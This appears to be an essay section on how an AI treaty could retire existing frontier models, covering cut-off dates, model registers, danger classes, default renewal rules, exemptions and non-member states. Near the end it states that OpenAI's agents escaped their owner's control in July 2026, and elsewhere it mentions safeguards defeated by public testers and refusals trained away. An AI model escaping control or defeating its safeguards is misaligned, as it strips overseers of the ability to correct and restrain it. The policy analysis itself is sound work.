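These figures are rough, but the rows differ so much that more exact figures would hardly change the conclusion. Ending open service would remove nearly all ordinary use of a model, even if thousands of copies survived. The law office, for example, would not send its clients' business to an illegal supplier just to save some typing.

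An illegal supplier could still make money, since sixteen H100s could in theory earn back their price of about $500,000 in a year. But the supplier has to find customers, and the police can find the supplier the same way customers do. A lawful company would lose the revenue from the retired model and would have less reason to keep so many chips or lobby for an extension. If it could run another retained model on the same chips, though, it would keep most of its customers and the chips.

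The effect on automated AI research might matter more. Choussat and Khoja consider an intelligence explosion the most dangerous path for AI. Automated research of that kind benefits from running many agents at once, and it also needs chips for experiments. A hidden group with 190 agents could do useful work around the clock, perhaps as much as a good-sized laboratory, but it would have almost no chips left to test its ideas. A company with 100,000 chips has enough for both. Retiring the model would deny the company more than a million agents, as long as inspectors also stopped it from giving the work to the next-best model. If the next-best model is only a few months behind, retiring one model at a time would slow this research very little.

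Some harms hardly depend on scale. Someone who wanted help with a biological weapon might need only a few thousand tokens, which the sixteen chips could produce in less than a second. Ending the public service would make that help harder to get, but a single surviving copy could be enough to provide it. The parties would do better to retire a model with such abilities while one company still holds every copy than to wait five years.

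## How a retirement schedule could be written

Governments had to settle much the same questions in each of the five international regimes, and they settled them differently.

| Regime | Cut-off | What holders kept | End date | Who decides | Default rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | A list of ships, settled by bargaining | 70 named capital ships | None of its own: an old ship went when its replacement was ready | The parties, by a new treaty | Ships stay | Building nearly stopped until the end of 1936, but so did many retirements |
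| Non-Proliferation Treaty | A nuclear test before 1 January 1967 | Five states' arsenals, with no limit on size | None | A majority of members that includes all five | Arsenals stay | All five still have nuclear weapons |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Entry into force in April 1997 | Declared stocks, until destruction | 10 years, or 15 with an extension | The members' yearly conference | Permission ends | Owners destroyed all declared stocks, but took 26 years |
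| Montreal Protocol | Level of production and use in 1986 (rich countries) | A shrinking share of that level | 1996 for rich countries, 2010 for developing ones | Members, by consensus or a qualified majority | Cuts take effect and exemptions lapse | Lawful CFC production ended |
| Smallpox stocks | None | Virus in two laboratories | 1999, then 2002, then none | The World Health Assembly, though the two holders can refuse | Virus stays | Both laboratories still have it |

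Holders gave up the most under the chemical weapons and ozone treaties, where permission expired unless members renewed it. Five cases are too few to prove that this default rule was the reason, especially since the owners of chemical weapons hardly wanted them any more and the makers of CFCs had substitutes to sell. But the default rule is something drafters can choose, unlike how much owners want to keep their models.

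### A cut-off date that does not reward a rush

The cut-off date should be earlier than the date negotiators announce it, because developers will otherwise use the remaining time to train larger models. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that installed computing capacity doubles every six months. At that rate, with an eighteen-month gap between the announcement and the cut-off, a developer could finish a training run up to 2³ = 8 times as large as its last one and lawfully keep the resulting model.

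In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns of a different rush, in which states that expect a ban stockpile chips to keep unmonitored capacity after it starts. A past cut-off for models does not prevent this, so chips need a reference date too. Scher and colleagues give parties 120 days after entry into force to find and register their large chip clusters. They also consider a staged process, covering data centers above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty, but note that this would give states more opportunities to hide chips.

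Drafters also have to say what must have happened to a model by the cutoff date for it to count as existing. Public release is easy to prove, because customers and outside testers saw it, but using it as the test leaves out models a company uses only internally. The end of training is a fairer test, but often only the developer's records show when training ended, and the developer can alter them. Governments could solve this by keeping records before they negotiate. In the second of the six stages that Scher and colleagues imagine, the United States and China notify each other of major training runs and deployments in advance. After a year of these notices, the two governments could pick any day in that year and know fairly well which models had existed by then.

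Any cut-off date would favour some parties over others. Suppose the parties chose 1 September 2026 and counted only released models. GPT-6 Astra would miss the cut-off by two days, since OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September. The United States would ask for an exception, as Japan did for the battleship *Mutsu*, and China would want something in return. A cut-off of 31 December would include Astra, but also any models that OpenAI's rivals released that autumn.

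Training runs under way at the cut-off date also need a rule. The simplest is to let the owner keep the last checkpoint saved before that date and forbid further training. A half-trained model is worth much less than a finished one, so owners would complain about the money they had spent. The naval powers gave in to a similar complaint and ended up with five extra battleships. Compensating the owner would probably be cheaper for everyone than letting it finish the model.

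### A register of models

Scher and colleagues include a register of chips in their draft, but not a register of models. Each party would list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in its large clusters and update the list every 90 days. It would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

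A register of models could borrow all of these rules. Each entry would list the owner, a hash of the weights, the computation used in training, the models it descends from, every host that has a copy, and the date when permission ends. A new host would need approval before receiving a copy. A copy would count as still existing until inspectors had watched its deletion, so an owner couldn't excuse a missing copy by saying that somebody must have erased it.

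The register can record who has permission, but inspectors can't use it to find a copy that the owner never entered, and Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. A company that wants to sell access to a model has to enter it, because nobody may run an unlisted one. An owner would have a motive to leave a copy out only if they wanted a spare for after the retirement date. If inspectors found the spare, they wouldn't have to prove that anyone had used it, since possession alone would be a violation.

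Owners will also find old models they had forgotten, on backup disks or with former contractors. Albania reported its chemical weapons eight years after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. Drafters should protect people who report models late, but a late report should not give anyone the right to run the model.

### Classes by danger

Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by what the finished model can do, but they use FLOP because nobody can predict a model's abilities with confidence before training it. Retained models already exist, so testers can examine their abilities directly. Tests may miss some abilities, though, and someone with better software may bring them out later. The parties would therefore have to repeat the tests and be able to move a model to a stricter class.

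The top class could use Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model. The definition covers any model that can cause catastrophic harm directly, that can substantially help someone develop a model that can, or that someone could modify to do either. The modification clause could cover many models, because anyone who has the weights can train away the refusals. In August 2026, Barnett assumed that existing systems fell outside the definition and that people could keep using them. On 1 September, OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity. That rating concerns hacking ability and isn't the same test as Barnett's, so Astra may not meet the definition, but the parties could no longer assume that all existing systems fall outside it.

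All other models can reasonably be sorted by the amount of computation used to train them, mainly because this is easy to check. The measure becomes less accurate over time, as developers learn to produce better models with less computation.

Governments would disagree over who assigns the classes, because each would want its rival's models in the top class and its own in the bottom one. In the MIRI draft, either the United States or China can veto a decision of the technical body, so the United States could veto a finding that Astra belonged in the top class. Drafters could instead start every model above 10²⁶ FLOP in the top class and let its owner apply to move it down, so that a veto would leave the model in the top class. Owners would accept this only if the testing were quick, because a class that lasts one year leaves little time for appeals.

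### Permitted changes

Owners will need to repair retained models, for instance when someone finds a prompt that gets around a refusal. Article IV of the MIRI draft has two rules for new training runs that would also suit repairs. The technical body approves a set of small changes in advance, and it can order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying abilities.

A version for retained models could allow listed repairs without further permission, limit the total computation anyone adds after the cut-off, and require a new test after every larger change. A model that then tested as more dangerous would move to a stricter class with an earlier end date. An owner who made an ordinary model much better at hacking would have that ability for a year at most and lose the model sooner than before. This works better than a ban on improvement because inspectors don't have to judge what the owner meant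 to achieve.

The register could also limit the number of chips on which each model runs, since a model can do more when it uses more computation on each problem. Barnett thinks these gains might force governments to monitor inference. But if dangerous gains take a lot of computation, only large clusters could supply it, and inspectors would be watching those anyway.

### Exemptions

Some people will have a good reason to go on using a model after its end date. The MIRI draft lets the technical body authorize larger training runs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its head considers safe. The United States or China can veto an exemption, but otherwise it stands, and the draft gives it no end date. If a retirement schedule copied that rule, a model could be kept running for decades in the name of safety research, much as stocks of the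 smallpox virus have been kept for research.

An exemption would be easier to end if it named one task, the result that would complete the task, the number of chips, and an end date. The agreement could also require the applicant to submit a plan for doing without the model, the condition that eventually worked for CFC inhalers. The exemption should be open to every party on equal terms, just as each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention may keep one tonne of nerve agent for research and protection.

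A laboratory allowed only 100 H100s could run about 1,200 copies of an agent at once if the model were similar to Mistral Large 3. That is plenty for studying how a model deceives its users, and it might also be enough for some useful work on a successor model. A research exemption should therefore specify where the laboratory may send the model's outputs.

### The default rule

Suppose every decision needs consensus, and some party objects with probability 0.8 at each of three independent reviews. If a model's permission expires unless the parties renew it, the model has to get through all three reviews without an objection:

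0.2³ = 0.008

If permission continues unless the parties end it, an objection saves the model, which survives as long as somebody objects every time:

0.8³ = 0.512

The second rule makes the model 64 times as likely to survive, with the same amount of disagreement among the parties. Real reviews aren't independent, because a government that objects one year will usually object the next. If the first review settled all three, the chances of survival would be 0.2 under the first rule and 0.8 under the second, still a fourfold difference.

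The calculation also assumes that renewing a model is as likely to draw an objection as retiring it. That may be wrong, because the states with a veto might all own frontier models. Under the MIRI draft, for example, the United States and China could each agree to renew the other's models. If the chance of an objection to renewal fell to 0.2, a model whose permission expires by default would survive with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, no worse than under the lenient rule. Expiry leads to retirement only if someone who can block a renewal wants the model retired. The parties could give the power to block renewals to states that own no frontier models.

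Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, existing models may be kept unless the Executive Council agrees to change the rules, but emergency changes to the limits lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them. Drafters could apply the second rule to retained models, so that permission to keep a model would lapse unless the Council approved it.

*Article XIV*, from a version of the treaty published online to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers another option. Amendments to the main text need every party's acceptance, but a change recommended by the Executive Council takes effect unless a party rejects it within 90 days. Treating silence as agreement is useful in a treaty with 150 members, many of which would never reply, but it wouldn't help against an owner, who would object before the deadline.

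A more promising design would make it easier to bring a retirement date forward than to postpone it. Two-thirds of the parties could vote for an earlier date, as members of the Montreal Protocol can for CFCs, while postponement would require consensus. Owners are unlikely to sign this without protection against a sudden vote, so the agreement might also guarantee a year's notice when a date is brought forward, except for models in the top class.

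Models that everyone wanted to keep could also expire by accident if a review were postponed. The pandemic, for example, delayed a review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty by more than two years. An automatic extension of 90 days would cover most postponed meetings. During the extension, owners could serve existing customers but not take on new ones, so they would gain little by causing a delay.

### An illustrative schedule

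The schedule below is an illustration, and no government or researcher has proposed it. It assumes a cut-off of 31 December 2026, entry into force on 1 January 2028 and a review every autumn. Permission expires by default, but the parties can postpone an end date by consensus, one year at a time and at most twice.

| Models | Permission ends | Years of use | Yearly reviews before the end date | Latest possible end |
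|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most dangerous, whatever their size | 1 January 2029 | 1 | 1 | 1 January 2031 |
| Others above 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 January 2031 | 3 | 3 | 1 January 2033 |
| The rest | 1 January 2033 | 5 | 5 | 1 January 2035 |

If some party objects to a postponement with probability 0.8 each time, a model gets both extra years with probability 0.2² = 0.04.

The last class, "the rest", needs a lower limit. Under the MIRI draft, a developer may train a new model with up to 10²⁴ FLOP if inspectors approve. Retiring an old model below that limit would achieve little, because its owner could apply to train an equivalent. The last class therefore makes sense only for models trained with between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The law office's drafting model, at 6 × 10²⁴, falls in this range. The office would notice no change for five years unless its supplier had been sending difficult cases to a larger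 model. By early 2032, the supplier would have to tell the office what would happen to its letters the following January.

Chemical weapons owners could leave their nerve agents until last, whereas this schedule starts with the most dangerous models. That order would affect countries unequally, because the United States has the strongest models and would probably have most of the top class. Between 2029 and 2031, the best model it could lawfully run might be no better than China's, and critics in Washington would say that the country had given away its lead. One answer is to put each country's strongest models in the top class even if they don't meet the danger test. China would then have to retire some models that nobody considers especially dangerous, and might reasonably object.

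Customers who lose one model will also move to the next, so the third class would carry most of the traffic by 2031. To prevent this, at each stage the parties could reduce the total number of chips running retained models, by the same percentage for every owner.

### How long the freeze should last

The freeze on new training has to outlast the retained models, or owners would spend the last year or two preparing to train replacements. The drafters should therefore write separate clauses for how long the freeze lasts and how long each class of model may run. Otherwise the parties would face the same all-or-nothing choice that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty faced in 1995.

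The most detailed study of how an AI agreement should end covers only the freeze on new training. Finke surveys eight agreements on nuclear, biological and naval arms, climate and the ozone layer, and finds that none includes a condition that would end the whole treaty once states had met it. They mostly provide for a dissatisfied state to leave. Finke then compares possible conditions for raising the limit on training, giving most weight to whether a condition tracks the real danger, and then considering how much freedom it leaves to governments, whether everyone can tell when states have met it, and whether earlier treaties have used something similar.

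A fixed period, such as five years, is easy to check and has plenty of precedent, but its end doesn't show that training has become safe. A council of experts could judge safety directly, though governments might not accept its judgment. A period without AI accidents would be weak evidence of safety, because models that behave well under a freeze reveal little about stronger ones. Anyone who wanted the freeze to continue could also cause an accident on purpose.

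Finke therefore recommends that the limits apply for five years while the parties work out conditions for relaxing them. The parties would set up a new organization to propose these conditions, which would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse, and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke takes the idea of two stages from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. Because AI moves much faster, however, Finke would start the limits at once and postpone only the decision on how to lift them.

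This plan fits badly with five years of use for retained models. The freeze would lapse unless the parties agreed to extend it, and that could happen in the same month as the last permissions end. A retirement schedule should instead keep the freeze in place unless the parties relax it, and end permissions unless the parties renew them. Governments would then be giving up more freedom than Finke thinks they would accept, and some might refuse to sign.

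The evidence that Finke discusses is more useful for deciding whether to keep an old model. Accidents involving a retained model are direct evidence about that model, although a government that wanted a rival's model retired could deliberately misuse it. The schedule could also require an owner asking for another year to show that the model's safeguards work. In an experiment Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a guarded system, and none of them got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days, so a renewal test should be open to anyone.

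A long freeze may also be hard to sustain. In the two-country example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped. Computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so two years into it a secret project would need only 5.74 months. The less time the other side has to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. Cooperation stops being worthwhile once that monitoring costs more than either country gains, which happens after 18.9 months. Joint safety research that both sides can verify extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months.

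All three results come before month 36, when the second class of models would retire in the illustrative schedule. The paper assumes the payoffs rather than estimating them, so the exact months mean little. But the mechanism is plausible, which is a reason for the parties to limit the growth of computing capacity from the start. In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council may cap yearly chip production for a similar reason, so that no country can stockpile enough chips to break out of the agreement quickly.

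### What would replace retired models

New small models could take the place of large retired ones. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP after three years would match

3³ × 10²⁴ = 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

of older training. In the illustrative schedule, models above 10²⁵ FLOP retire at exactly that point, and developers could by then train their equals within the limit.

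Threefold a year is the low end of Barnett's range, which goes up to 60-fold. The table shows how long it would take at each rate for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP to match an older, larger one.

| Old model's training | At 3 times a year | At 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP (the law office's model) | 1.6 years | 5 months |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.2 years | 13 months |

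Progress would probably be slower during a freeze, and it is uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind current language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress.

The parties could respond by lowering the limit every year. They would then have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips. The MIRI draft leaves up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and at a threefold rate that allowance would have to shrink to

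16 ÷ 3³ ≈ 0.6

of one chip after three years. Inspectors would be tracking individual machines, and before long ordinary computers.

The alternative is to restrict research, which Scher and colleagues dislike but consider necessary. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some such limits. The draft would restrict work on more efficient training and better AI chips, while leaving people free to build AI for particular uses such as medical diagnosis. Enforcement might be feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 researchers. But if models can do the research themselves, monitoring researchers will achieve far less, so a model that is good at AI research belongs in the top class even if it could never help anyone build a weapon.

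Replacement can make a model easier to retire. Rich countries gave up CFCs early largely because they had other refrigerants. If the law office's supplier can train a small model that writes letters equally well, it will have no reason to fight for an extension in 2033. But replacement defeats the purpose of retirement if the new model also has the ability for which the parties retired the old one. A limit on FLOP can't separate these cases. The parties would need to test new models for the abilities that define the top class and refuse permission to any that have them. This goes further than the reviews in the MIRI draft, which mainly help the technical body decide whether to change its thresholds.

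### States outside the agreement

Suppose the parties retire their large models in 2031 while a country outside the agreement keeps running models of the same age. If the parties had only frozen training, they would stay ahead until that country trained something better than what they had. Retirement reduces the parties' own capabilities, so the outsider could overtake them without training anything, perhaps using only a model that somebody had downloaded in 2026. Governments would then be asking their citizens to give up useful tools, and their armed forces to give up defensive ones, for the benefit of a state that had refused to join.

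Finke would include a right to withdraw only because a non-member might catch up with the agreement's members. In Finke's scenario, China and the NATO countries have an agreement, and a non-member obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and begins to build a data center. Plans for the largest data centers allow at least 12 months for construction, but the fastest completed so far took about four. If a member had to wait longer than that before leaving, the non-member might catch up first. Finke therefore recommends four months' notice, which is shorter than in almost three-quarters of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

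Scher and colleagues chose a notice period of 12 months and would also require a departing state to give up its large chip clusters. Their rule protects the remaining members, whereas Finke's protects the departing state. For retained models, even four months' notice may be too generous to a departing state that holds a sealed copy, because it could load the model within hours. The agreement should require the copy to stay sealed until the notice period ends.

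The parties' main leverage over an outsider is its need for chips. Under the MIRI draft, members would by default refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-members, and they could also stop renting them computing capacity or access to models. AI chips typically stay useful for only a few years, so an outsider's fleet would shrink, though it would not disappear. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and Barnett points out that the number of chips in smaller countries is rising fast and would be hard to reduce.

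Members could threaten force against a country that merely runs a five-year-old model, but the draft's article on force wouldn't cover it. The article allows sabotage, seizure and, as a last resort, military strikes against anyone trying to build superintelligence. Bombing data centers for running an old model would also be hard to defend. Sanctions would be more proportionate, though they didn't stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

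A clause that suspends retirement would be more useful. The parties could postpone a class's end date for as long as the technical body finds that a non-member is running comparable models on more than, say, 10,000 chips. Owners would have an incentive to exaggerate what non-members were doing, or to help one reach the threshold, so the finding should come from inspectors and lapse after a year unless they reconfirm it.

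How much the objection matters depends on why a model is dangerous. If the main fear is that it will escape its owner's control, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, switching it off makes the owner safer whatever other countries do. Similarly, the United States went on destroying its chemical weapons when Russia had barely begun. If the fear is that criminals will use a public service to make biological weapons, closing the service still helps, though less if they can turn to a foreign one. The objection is much stronger in cybersecurity, because defenders need models about as good as the attackers'. A state might sensibly withdraw a hacking model from public use but keep it for its own network defenders until outsiders had lost theirs.

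In 2029 few outsiders would have the chips to train a model as capable as Astra, so the parties could retire the top class on a fixed date without losing much of their advantage. By 2031 or 2033 an outsider might have caught up with the models in the later classes, so the suspension clause would be worth including for those.
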